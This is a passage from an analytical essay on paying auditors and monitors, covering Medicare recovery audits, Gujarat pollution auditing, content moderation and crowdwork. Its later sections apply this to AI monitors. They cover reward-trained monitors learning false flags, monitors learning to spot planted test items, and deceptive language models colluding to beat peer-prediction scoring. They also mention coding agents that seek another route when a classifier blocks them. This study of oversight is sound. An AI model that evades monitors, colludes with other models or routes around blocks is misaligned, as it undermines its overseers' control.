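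The accuracy bonus discourages false flags more than its size suggests, though, because it applies to all of an auditor's findings. Suppose an auditor has 100 findings of $5,000 each, 98 of them correct, and a base fee of 15%. The bonus raises its fee to 15.6%, so it earns $78,000 if none are reversed. One more false flag would bring in about $490 after the expected refund if the fee stayed at 15%. But the flag also lowers the accuracy score to 97%, which reduces the fee on every other finding, leaving the auditor about $470 worse off.

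This works only if the accuracy check identifies such flags as wrong at least half the time. It also stops working once accuracy falls below 95%, because the auditor then has no bonus left to lose and again earns money from each additional false flag. CMS can still respond by withdrawing topics or ending the contract.

### Which claims the auditors open

A percentage fee also affects where an auditor looks. GAO found that hospital inpatient claims made up 78% of the recovery auditors' reviews in 2013 and 47% in 2014, though they accounted for only about 30% of improper payments. Inpatient care is expensive, so an error there brings a larger fee. The contractors that process Medicare's claims, whose pay from CMS is based on their costs, focused their reviews on doctors' bills and medical equipment, and equipment had the highest error rate.

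The two groups have different duties, so their pay may not explain the whole difference. But GAO judged that the auditors' focus on inpatient claims was consistent with their financial incentives and did not meet CMS's expectation that they review every kind of claim. CMS then took steps to broaden the reviews, and by fiscal 2022 inpatient claims accounted for about a quarter of the money collected.

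In fiscal 2022, the auditors found an improper payment in 34% of the 323,517 sets of records that providers sent them. If they had flagged every claim with any chance of bringing a fee, they would presumably have reported far more. Providers still had to assemble all the records, including the two thirds in which the auditors found no improper payment.

Because recovery auditors are paid out of recovered money, they also usually review claims after Medicare has paid them. They have no financial reason to help prevent improper payments, much like Landes and Posner's enforcer who lets a planned crime go ahead. From 2012 to 2014, CMS tried paying recovery auditors a share of the claims they denied before payment, and its officials considered the trial a success. GAO recommended that CMS ask Congress to allow this permanently, but the health department disagreed.

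The percentage fee looks more cost-effective in GAO's figures. Recovery auditors cost CMS $158 per review and identified $14 in improper payments for every dollar they received. A contractor that CMS paid on a cost basis to carry out special studies cost $256 per review and identified $7 per dollar. The recovery auditors' preference for expensive claims probably explains some of their advantage, and the amounts identified include findings that providers could still overturn.

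### How often the auditors are wrong

CMS and the American Hospital Association have published very different figures for how often appeals succeed. CMS reported that providers won 18.1% of appeals in fiscal 2013. The association, whose members lose money when a finding stands, said that hospitals appealed 50% of denials in the first quarter of 2014 and won 66% of those appeals. California Healthline's *RAC Program Recouped $3B for Medicare in FY 2013, Report Finds* gives both figures and notes that the association counted only final decisions.

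That difference in counting could explain much of the gap. In its 2022 figures, CMS counts the decision at each level separately. If a hospital loses twice and then wins at the third level, CMS records one success in three decisions, while the hospital records one appeal and one win. If CMS counted the same way in 2013, its figure would understate how often hospitals eventually won. The association's figure leaves out unfinished appeals, and the association was campaigning against the auditors.

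The auditors' trade coalition cited the 2013 report as proof of the programme's success. CMS has pointed to the refund rule and to the independent accuracy scores. Kauffman's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy* reported that the 2012 scores ranged from 92.5% to 97.2%. The scores covered only claims that the auditors had flagged, so they measured precision. An auditor could have missed any number of overpayments without lowering its score.

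By fiscal 2022, the auditors' accuracy scores were between 97% and 99%, but providers fully or partly won 42% of first-level appeal decisions, 36% of second-level decisions and 30% of third-level decisions. Their first-level wins equalled about 12% of the 208,770 claims on which the auditors collected money that year, and the amount overturned equalled 25% of the money collected. Appeals decided in one year can concern findings from earlier years, so the 12% and 25% figures are approximate.

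Providers presumably appeal the findings they think are wrong, so 42% is probably too high as an error rate for all findings. But 12% would be right only if every unappealed finding was correct. If the first-level reviewers judged correctly, the true rate was probably between the two, well above the 1% to 3% that the accuracy scores suggest.

The accuracy checkers and the appeal reviewers may have seen different evidence. A hospital can produce a missing document after the auditor has made its finding, and in that case a checker might reasonably score the original finding as correct. Even so, an accuracy bonus does little to discourage doubtful flags if the checker accepts most of the findings that providers would get overturned on appeal.

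Appeals also take up other people's time, and an auditor that makes a doubtful finding pays only part of the cost of resolving it. CMS spent $454.1 million on the programme in fiscal 2013, according to RevCycleIntelligence. Auditors' fees made up $301.7 million of that, and the rest went on processing appeals, adjusting claims, support contractors and oversight.

Bricker's *CMS awards next round of RAC contracts* described a backlog so large that by 2016 appeals took several years. The American Hospital Association had sued the health department in 2014 over missed deadlines, and in 2018 a federal judge ordered the department to clear the backlog by the end of fiscal 2022. If auditors make more doubtful findings, appeals take longer. The delay gives providers a reason not to contest smaller findings, which makes doubtful findings more profitable and can lead auditors to make more of them.

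### The savings from being watched

The best evidence in the programme's favour is Maggie Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2023). Shi used differences in audit intensity, across hospitals and across patients, that were plausibly unrelated to how the hospitals behaved. Simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading, because hospitals that bill badly may attract more audits.

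Every dollar that Medicare spent on monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the saving came from care that hospitals stopped providing rather than from money that auditors reclaimed. Shi found no evidence that the audits harmed the health of the patients they affected. Hospitals afraid of false flags might also turn away people who need treatment, but if they had done so on a large scale, some of those patients would probably have become sicker.

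The audits raised hospitals' administrative costs, mostly at the start, when hospitals invested in technology to assess whether care was medically necessary. *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (Shi, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, estimated that hospitals spent $173 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Combined with the later draft's savings estimate, that is about $4 to $5 in compliance costs for each dollar spent on monitoring. Although the two figures come from different versions of the study, the savings are large enough to cover such costs several times over.

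Shi compared more auditing with less and did not compare ways of paying auditors. Hospitals might respond just as strongly to auditors who checked as many claims for a fixed fee. The percentage fee also doesn't reward the larger part of the benefit, which comes from hospitals no longer admitting patients who don't need a bed. Medicare saves money when a hospital avoids such an admission, but the auditor loses a possible finding.

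The programme has since become much smaller. After fees, appeals and other costs, it returned about $3 billion to Medicare in fiscal 2013 but only $221 million in fiscal 2022. MedPAC describes the current audit topics as well defined, such as drugs in multidose vials and missing billing codes for surgical assistants. These leave auditors less room for doubtful judgements. But the savings Shi found came from audits of unnecessary hospital admissions, which require more judgement, so CMS may have given up some deterrence in return for fewer disputes.

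### AI reviewers and flags that nobody contests

CMS restricts AI in recovery audits but is also testing a scheme that pays AI companies a share of the spending they prevent. The trial, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run through 2031. The companies review selected treatments, such as nerve stimulators and spinal steroid injections, before Medicare pays for them. Providers can request approval before treatment or have the company review the claim afterward.

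For a claim denied after treatment, CMS pays the company a percentage of what Medicare would have paid, adjusted for the company's accuracy and timeliness. If the company refuses a request made before treatment, it gets paid only if the provider doesn't resubmit the request and win approval within 120 days, according to the National Law Review. The company can therefore earn a fee for a wrongful refusal if the provider gives up.

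According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes that this gives the companies no incentive to deny requests, because their incentive is to decide correctly the first time. The agency also plans to monitor denials, reduce payments for poor work and remove companies if necessary. The digital-rights group EFF argues that paying for averted spending does create an incentive to deny care, and that the AI's recommendation may sway the clinicians who must review every denial.

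EFF is right about the basic payment, since contractors earn a share of the savings when a denial stands and nothing when they approve treatment. Whether the accuracy adjustment cancels this incentive depends on how large the adjustment is and how many wrongful denials CMS detects. Wrongful denials also matter more than mistakes in recovery audits, because a hospital can get its money back by winning an appeal, but a refund to Medicare doesn't help a patient who went without treatment.

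The companies receive this money, not their AI models, but a company can earn more by setting its model to deny more readily. When a developer trains a monitor with rewards, the same incentive acts directly on the model. The monitor's flags may also be challenged even less often than an auditor's, because a coding agent blocked by a classifier will usually look for another route, as Claude Code does, and has no reason to file a complaint.

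Suppose someone contests only 2% of a monitor's false flags, 70% of those challenges succeed, and the developer counts every other flag as correct. Training would then favour false flags unless the penalty for a reversal were at least about 70 times the reward for a flag, as in the last row of the table. The monitor would probably also learn slowly from the penalty, because nearly 99% of its false flags would still earn the reward.

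A developer can avoid this by sending a random sample of flags to a careful reviewer, rather than waiting for complaints, and leaving the other flags out of the training score. A model doesn't need a score for every flag, whereas human auditors expect to be paid for all their work. If the reviewer recognises 70% of the false flags in the sample, a penalty of 0.43 times the reward is enough, as in the table's first row. The developer still needs to backcheck passed items, because otherwise the monitor could raise its score by flagging only the most obvious violations.

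If an AI monitor is also rewarded by the size of its findings, training may teach it to exaggerate their severity. The reviewer then has to check the severity rating as well as the violation.

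## Pollution auditors in Gujarat, paid for accuracy

Unlike Medicare's recovery auditors, who earn more by finding more, pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had an incentive to find less, because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator that stopped factories from choosing or paying their auditors and later paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors became much less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

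### Auditors hired by the factory

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons of the year, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends the readings to the regulator. Under the rules, an auditor that files false readings can lose its certificate, but the regulator did very little checking, and a plant that disliked its auditor's readings could hire another one.

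Audit prices suggest that some auditors never took the readings. Plants paid about $480 on average (at the study's exchange rate of 50 rupees to the dollar), and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about $800.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers placed only 19% there. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the engineers found, even though factories would have welcomed such readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest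 that making up a figure just under the limit took less effort than measuring, so auditors probably filed some of the false reports to save work as well as to please the client.

### The reform and its effects

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. A plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor chosen at random. The auditor received a flat $900 from a central fund, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.

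Auditors knew about the backchecks from the start, but in the first year they all received the same fee and nobody specified a penalty for inaccuracy. In the second year, the more accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

Backchecks at both groups of plants late in the second year give the clearest comparison:

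| Share of readings, all pollutants | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. The backchecks covered readings that auditors had reported as legal, so they could reveal violations the auditors had missed, which Medicare's accuracy scores cannot do. Some misreporting remained. Auditors under the new rules reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

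The improvement came from the same firms reporting differently, not from attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules. The firms continued to report more leniently wherever the factory was still the client.

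About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Much of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance.

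The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, probably because the regulator was most likely to act on an accurate report about them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, but over 70% of the time when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

The researchers also tested extra government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report to the study's funder, gives preliminary results. Doubling inspections from two to four a year produced more citations but no clear fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, too close to the estimated fall from better audits to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

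### What the bonus added

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change alone, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. A plant could still pay its auditor on the side if there were no backchecks. Auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win more clients without random assignment, and auditors could not afford to take the measurements without an adequate fee.

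The package did work without the bonus in the first year. From the beginning, auditors under the new rules reported pollution about 0.22 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old rules. They earned the same fee whatever they reported, so this was pay per review with backchecks. They may also have expected the regulator to drop anyone who failed the backchecks.

The gap then narrowed during the first year and jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. This is decent evidence that the bonus helped, but at about the same time the researchers also reassigned the auditors and showed each one how the scoring formula worked by applying it to the first year's readings. Learning that someone was comparing the numbers might have made auditors more careful even without a bonus.

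The researchers could also measure the jump only in reported pollution, not in accuracy, because they had no first-year backchecks under the old rules for comparison. The higher readings were probably more accurate, though, because auditors under the new rules still reported slightly too little pollution on average at the end of the second year.

Duflo and colleagues interpret the narrowing gap as a sign that plants were becoming cleaner, but that may be only part of the explanation. Apart from the jump, reported pollution under the new rules fell by about 0.22 standard deviations a year relative to the comparison group, or 0.44 over two years. Measured emissions fell by only 0.21, and by less among the plants that filed audits. Auditors may also have relaxed as months passed without a penalty, though both estimates are imprecise.

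The bonus alone was too small to make honest work more profitable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the readings cost an auditor about $520 more than inventing them. Under the flat fee of $900, an honest auditor would keep $380 and a dishonest one the full amount. With the bonus, an honest auditor in the top half would keep $530, while a dishonest one in the bottom quarter would keep $700. Inventing the readings would therefore pay $170 more, even without a bribe. If these estimates are right, fear of losing future work must have made up the difference, as in Becker and Stigler's argument for well-paid inspectors.

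The scoring formula had weaknesses too. It averaged the differences between audits and backchecks across pollutants, so overstating one pollutant could cancel out understating another. Because it also ranked auditors against each other, half of them would receive the top rate even if they all became less accurate.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a false report is worth B to the auditor, in bribes or saved effort, and the principal backchecks a share c of reports. If the auditor keeps B even when caught, a penalty P removes the profit when

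P > B/c.

If one report in five is checked, the penalty must exceed 5B. For an auditor who saves $520 by inventing readings, that would be more than $2,600, nearly three times the fee for the audit. If the auditor also forfeits the $520 when caught, the penalty only has to exceed 4B.

These figures assume that a backcheck always exposes a false report and never contradicts an honest one. Neither assumption is realistic, because pollution varies from day to day. If a backcheck contradicts half of false reports and 5% of honest ones, lying raises the chance of failing it by only 45 percentage points. The penalty then has to exceed about $5,800, and the fee has to cover the average of about $58 per audit that honest auditors lose in penalties.

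Dismissal works differently from a fine because the principal can impose it only once. An audit team in Gujarat can audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has a one-in-five chance of a backcheck, a team that falsifies one report has a 20% chance of losing its job, and a team that falsifies all 15 has a 96% chance. If the team gains B from each false report, losing the job must cost it more than 5B to deter a single false report, but more than 15.5B to deter it from falsifying all 15. A fine for each false report avoids this problem because the total fine rises with the number of false reports.

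Gujarat kept the random assignment and fixed fees but not the backchecks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that funded the study, the changes took effect in January 2015, and by 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the current system, in which plants pay a fixed fee and software picks the auditor. Having plants pay is less of a problem when they control neither the amount nor the choice of auditor. But without backchecks c is close to zero, and an auditor can still invent readings or take bribes. The experiment did not test this partial version.

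India's national rules also leave gaps. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause lets auditors accept audits assigned by a project's owner.

### Planting known violations

The principal can also check a monitor by planting violations instead of repeating inspections. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract by the economist Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI developer can easily do this by inserting a harmful command into a log, whereas a regulator can hardly ask a factory to pollute on purpose.

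Planting violations is most useful when real ones are rare, because backchecks then seldom find a miss. Each planted violation tests recall directly. If the monitor catches 45 of 50, its true recall on such items is probably between 79% and 96%.

The penalty for missing a planted violation is calculated the same way as for backchecks. If one item in 200 is planted and skipping an inspection saves the monitor ten cents, the penalty for each miss must be more than $20. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, a paper on paying online workers to rate things, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) call both planted items and random checks very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate a crowd. This objection is weaker for AI monitors, because a penalty in a training score costs the developer no money and a program can generate many of the test items.

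But if one model writes all the planted items, the monitor may learn in training to spot that model's style. Its measured recall would then be high even if it missed most real violations.

### Paying monitors for agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, the principal can compare monitors with each other. But paying two monitors whenever their verdicts on the same item match discourages careful work if violations are rare, because two monitors that pass everything without looking will always match and will earn more than two that check each item.

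Dasgupta and Ghosh correct this by subtracting the agreement that would be expected anyway. If one monitor flags a share x of its other items and the second flags a share y, their verdicts would match by chance with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Each monitor's pay for an item is

1 if the verdicts match, otherwise 0, minus [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)].

The table applies both rules to monitors that catch 90% of violations and flag 5% of acceptable items, assuming that 1% of items are violations and that the monitors' errors are independent.

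| What both monitors do | Average pay for simple agreement | Agreement expected anyway | Average pay under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every item | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.014 |
| Pass everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag 6% of items at random | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0 |

Only monitors that inspect the items earn anything under the corrected rule. Such methods are called peer prediction because they reward a report for what it reveals about other people's reports.

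The reward for honest work is small when violations are rare. It would take about 1,700 shared items before an average reward of 0.014 was clearly above zero. If half the items were violations, the same monitors would average 0.36, and that average would be clearly above zero almost immediately.

The rule also determines the threshold at which monitors flag. A monitor gains by flagging an item when the other monitor is more likely than usual to flag it. If their errors are independent, the monitor therefore does best by flagging any item whose chance of being a violation is above the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, that includes an item with a 2% chance of being a violation, even if the principal considers a false flag as bad as a miss. A principal could avoid this by collecting probabilities from the monitors and choosing the threshold itself.

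Shared shortcuts are a more serious problem. Suppose both monitors flag every file whose name begins with a letter from A to M, and that this covers half the files. Their verdicts always match, while chance agreement is only 0.5, so they earn 0.5 per item, about 35 times what honest inspection pays. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting give the highest pay of any stable arrangement, but their model assumes that a rater who makes no effort can only guess, which rules out such shortcuts. AI monitors with the same weights may share many of them without colluding.

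A few trusted reviewers could help. In the same model, full effort becomes essentially the only stable arrangement if there is even a small chance that one of an item's raters is honest and more accurate than a coin toss. The principal doesn't need to know which rater that is.

### Peer prediction with AI models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer served as the hint earns

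log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it).

If the hint raises the probability from 20% to 60%, it earns about 1.1. A misleading hint that lowers it to 10% earns −0.7, and an uninformative one that leaves it at 20% earns 0.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from an ordinary AI judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

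Peer prediction's advantage over AI judges depends on the predictor being much weaker than the models it scores. AI judges did worse than guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold gap. But in a separate test of how well scores tracked correctness, a 7-billion-parameter judge did better than any of the peer-prediction setups. With a predictor of that size, high peer-prediction scores went with wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Averaged by topic, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics, hardly at all in the humanities, and negatively in general knowledge.

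Collusion remains an unsolved problem for peer prediction. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive models scored better once they made up half the group. With a much smaller predictor, honest models still scored better when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. These models were answering questions, not monitoring an agent, but a group of AI monitors could fail in the same way. If most of them share a blind spot, peer prediction may penalise the one that correctly flags a violation.

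## Content moderators, paid by the hour or item and scored on accuracy

Content moderators decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules. Their work is harder to check than an auditor's reading from a factory chimney, which an engineer can repeat, because a moderator's decision can often only be compared with another person's. Platforms such as Facebook and TikTok typically hire moderators through outsourcing companies. Moderators usually earn a wage plus a bonus that depends on their speed and on how often a quality reviewer agrees with them. People who label data for AI models or grade the models' answers often work under similar measures.

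### Wages, bonuses and targets

Some moderators have never had a copy of their contract. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, helped five of them in Kenya and Nigeria use European data-protection law to request their records from two outsourcing companies, Teleperformance and Sama. Four received a contract or an appointment letter. Teleperformance paid 30,000 to 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $230 to $280, and Sama paid 60,000 including an allowance. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts did not define. The workers said they never saw their scores, and some said they met their targets and got no bonus. One worker at Sama received a performance rating of zero and a pay rise in the same annual review.

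Bonuses can make up much more of a moderator's income. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, based on a survey of 206 moderators and more than forty interviews, reports that productivity bonuses were up to half of total pay for many of those interviewed. The labour-rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in four countries for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). One worker in Ghana told Equidem that the bonus was 72% of his income, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Both organisations campaign for these workers and neither drew a random sample, so the figures show how large a share of pay bonuses can be, but not what share is typical. In a small American sample in *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 11 of 19 moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and eight worked directly for a large technology company.

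Moderators have little time for each item. Those in India handle about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, according to research by Tania Chatterjee described in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Workers in Colombia and Kenya told Equidem they had 7 to 12 seconds per case.

Older accounts describe a similar system. TBIJ's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) reports that a TikTok moderator in Bogotá in 2022 had a target of 900 videos a day and could earn a bonus worth a quarter of his base salary. Gebrekidan's *Content moderation* (2024), based on her own time at Sama and interviews with former colleagues, reports that Facebook moderators there had 50 seconds per item between 2021 and 2023. They could earn $100 every three months but lost it if their accuracy fell below 90%.

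UNI Global Union says that platforms largely set the performance measures and outsourcing companies apply them. One such company, Conectys, advertises that a team reached 94.69% accuracy against a target of 91.97%, and 113% of its productivity target. Platforms can also use their contracts with these companies to limit the strain on moderators. Google tells its suppliers to give moderators paid wellness breaks and to limit their work with sensitive material to five hours a day.

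An outsourcing company that employs its own quality reviewers has a reason to want lenient ones, because high accuracy scores help it keep the contract. The moderators benefit from leniency too. A platform would have to re-check some of the decisions itself to notice the leniency.

Time targets can also reward activity that isn't work. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 African moderators and interviewed 15. One interviewee described finishing about 20 reported videos and then refreshing an empty queue for the rest of the hour. His managers tracked how much of his time he spent using the system, and he risked a warning letter if the figure dropped.

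### The cost of a second look

The pressure to hurry is clearest under piece rates, which are common on crowdwork websites, where anyone can sign up to do small online tasks. A worker paid 10 cents an item earns $12 an hour by spending 30 seconds on each, but only $6 by spending 60.

A penalty for mistakes can make the slower pace worthwhile, but it has to be large. Suppose the worker gets 10% of items wrong at 30 seconds and 4% wrong at 60 seconds. If each mistake costs the worker L dollars, the two speeds pay the same when

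120 × (0.10 − 0.10L) = 60 × (0.10 − 0.04L),

which gives L = $0.625, more than six times the fee for the item. If the principal re-checks only 2% of items, the penalty for each mistake it finds has to be $31.25. The worker would then average only $4.50 an hour at either speed, so the principal would also have to raise the fee, and the penalty along with it.

A monthly wage with a daily quota creates similar pressure. A moderator with 19 seconds per item who spends two minutes on a difficult post has to save about five seconds on each of the next 20. Chatterjee watched moderators through screen-sharing and saw them pick the items they could judge quickly and leave the complicated ones. Moderators told UNI Global Union that they watched videos at double or triple speed. Some also turned off the tool that blurs disturbing images, because they couldn't label blurred images precisely enough and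 their performance scores dropped.

### How a quality reviewer's opinion becomes a score

Speed targets alone would reward guessing, so employers also measure accuracy. They usually recheck a regular sample of decisions, according to *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the professional association TSPA. A decision counts as an error if the quality reviewer disagrees with it, and removing the right post under the wrong rule can count as one too. Some platforms also insert items with known answers, like the planted violations an AI developer might use, or find errors through users' appeals, which mainly reveal wrongful removals.

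A moderator who wants a high score has to predict what the quality reviewer will decide. Suppose a moderator who knows the local dialect thinks a post is 80% likely to be a threat. The reviewer doesn't know the dialect and has a 70% chance of letting the post through. The moderator then has a 70% chance of matching the reviewer by passing the post and a 30% chance by removing it. The score therefore rewards the moderator for ignoring the knowledge of the dialect that the employer hired them for.

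One argument for scoring this way is that a platform wants the same post to get the same verdict whoever sees it, and a moderator who can predict a well-trained reviewer's verdict provides that consistency. A quality analyst quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms failed to adequately moderate genocidal content during Tigray war* said that a verdict depends on "what policy says", not on what the moderator knows. But the score measures consistency with the reviewer, so it is only as accurate as the reviewer is.

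When only a small sample of decisions is checked, bonuses depend partly on luck. Suppose a moderator agrees with the reviewer 92% of the time, needs 90% for the bonus, and has 50 decisions checked each month. The moderator will miss the bonus in about 20% of months, while a colleague whose true rate is 88% will get it in 44% of months. Checking 500 decisions would cut those chances to about 4% and 10%, at ten times the cost.

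### Ambiguous posts and changing rules

Moderators often disagree even when they have no targets to meet. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million log entries by volunteer moderators on Reddit and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Disagreement can be much more common on difficult subjects. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes an experiment in which seven people, including journalists, activists and former moderators, labelled posts about the 2020–22 war in northern Ethiopia. They disagreed on 71% of posts at first and on 40% after discussing them. Majority voting gave a different label from discussion 51% of the time.

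These disagreements limit how high an accuracy score can go. Suppose a moderator matches the reviewer on 98% of clear posts and 60% of ambiguous ones. If one post in seven is ambiguous, the moderator scores 92.6%. If 40% are ambiguous, the moderator scores 82.8% while working just as carefully. With a 90% target, the moderator would lose the bonus once more than about 21% of posts were ambiguous.

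In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a moderator from Tigray said that during the war, an automated system sent him many posts that could have been either hate speech or news. He said these posts made it harder to keep up his speed and accuracy, which affected his bonuses.

Rule changes have a similar effect. If a change affects 5% of posts and the quality reviewer learns of it before the moderator does, the moderator's score can fall by five percentage points until the moderator learns of it too. A Colombian moderator told UNI Global Union that the quality standard "changes every month" and that workers always lost their bonuses. TSPA's list of the usual causes of errors also includes training updates that fail to reach one office and policy that is confusing or changes quickly.

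Moderators often have little chance to dispute a score. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that software scored them with little explanation or opportunity to appeal. Moderators interviewed for the Tigray study said their employer settled disagreements by majority vote, so the largest ethnic group usually won, and that the platform's representatives generally had the final say. A 2020 NYU Stern report found that arguments with quality reviewers took up moderators' time and soured the workplace. Under a piece rate or a quota, a moderator could review ten 30-second items in the time a five-minute dispute takes, so many small scoring errors probably go unchallenged, as small Medicare claims do.

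An employer could reduce the problem by having two quality reviewers judge each sampled post separately and scoring the moderator only when they agree. Their disagreements would show which rules need clarifying. This would double the reviewing work, and two reviewers with the same training could still make the same mistake.

### Removal or leniency

It is unclear whether these schemes lead moderators to remove too much or too little. Chatterjee found both errors but did not measure which was more common. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps while making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove posts that only needed demoting. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words automatically, which can take down innocent posts. But when they put off complicated cases, harmful posts stayed online.

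An accuracy score can push moderators toward either removing or approving posts. If every verdict that matches the reviewer's counts the same, an unsure moderator scores best by giving the verdict the reviewer gives more often for that sort of post. Users or software have already picked out many of the posts that moderators see, so the usual verdict may be removal in some queues and approval in others. Unless the employer weights the errors differently, a missed death threat also lowers the score only as much as a wrongly removed joke. To find out which way the score pushes moderators, a researcher would have to vary their pay or targets at random and have independent experts re-decide both the removed and the approved posts.

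### Experiments on paying for quality

Researchers have run such experiments on other kinds of crowdwork. In an early experiment, Mason and Watts found that higher pay per task led people to complete more tasks but not to do each one better. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested when paying for performance helps. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website where customers can reject work, leaving the worker unpaid and with a lower approval rating. Each task paid 50 cents, and some workers could earn a $1 bonus for good work.

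| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Needed for the $1 bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 20 planted typos in an article | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | 75% of the typos that other workers found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Say whether 20 pairs of images are identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | 80% correct | More correct answers |
| Copy out handwriting | No clear link | 90% of words correct | No clear effect |
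| Transcribe speech in heavy accents | No clear link | 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | No clear effect |

The bonus helped only where extra effort could improve the work. Workers copying handwriting already got about 95% of words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech got only 75% right, but apparently could not make out the rest however hard they tried.

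In the typo experiment, which 1,000 people completed, workers also found 1.3 more typos each when everyone got the extra dollar regardless of quality. This cost $1.50 per worker, while the performance bonus cost $0.97 on average. In the image task, the performance bonus produced better work than a flat $1.50.

Ho and colleagues explain why higher flat pay can help by pointing to the fear of rejection. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

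p × Pr(base pay | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base pay, b the bonus and c(q) the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. If p rises, a worker who isn't sure what the customer will accept has more to lose from a rejection and so takes more care. When Ho and colleagues promised to pay anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. This could also explain Mason and Watts's result, because their instructions may have already shown people what acceptable work looked like.

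The size of the bonus and the standard for earning it mattered too. A five-cent bonus made no visible difference, but each extra dollar was associated with finding 1.4 more typos. Requiring workers to find every typo that others had found did not clearly help, perhaps because some gave up. Workers told to find 25% of the typos that others had found did much better than those told to find five, although the text had 20 typos, so the two targets were roughly equal. Not knowing the exact target apparently made people try harder, which gives employers a reason to keep targets vague. But these tasks took about nine minutes, while a moderator may work under a vague target for years.

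Another experiment, by Shaw and others, compared 14 incentive schemes and found little difference between most of them. The bonuses were only three cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. Of the four schemes that paid for performance, only the one that penalised workers for disagreeing with others' answers clearly changed the quality of the work. Even a tiny penalty for disagreement can therefore affect people's work.

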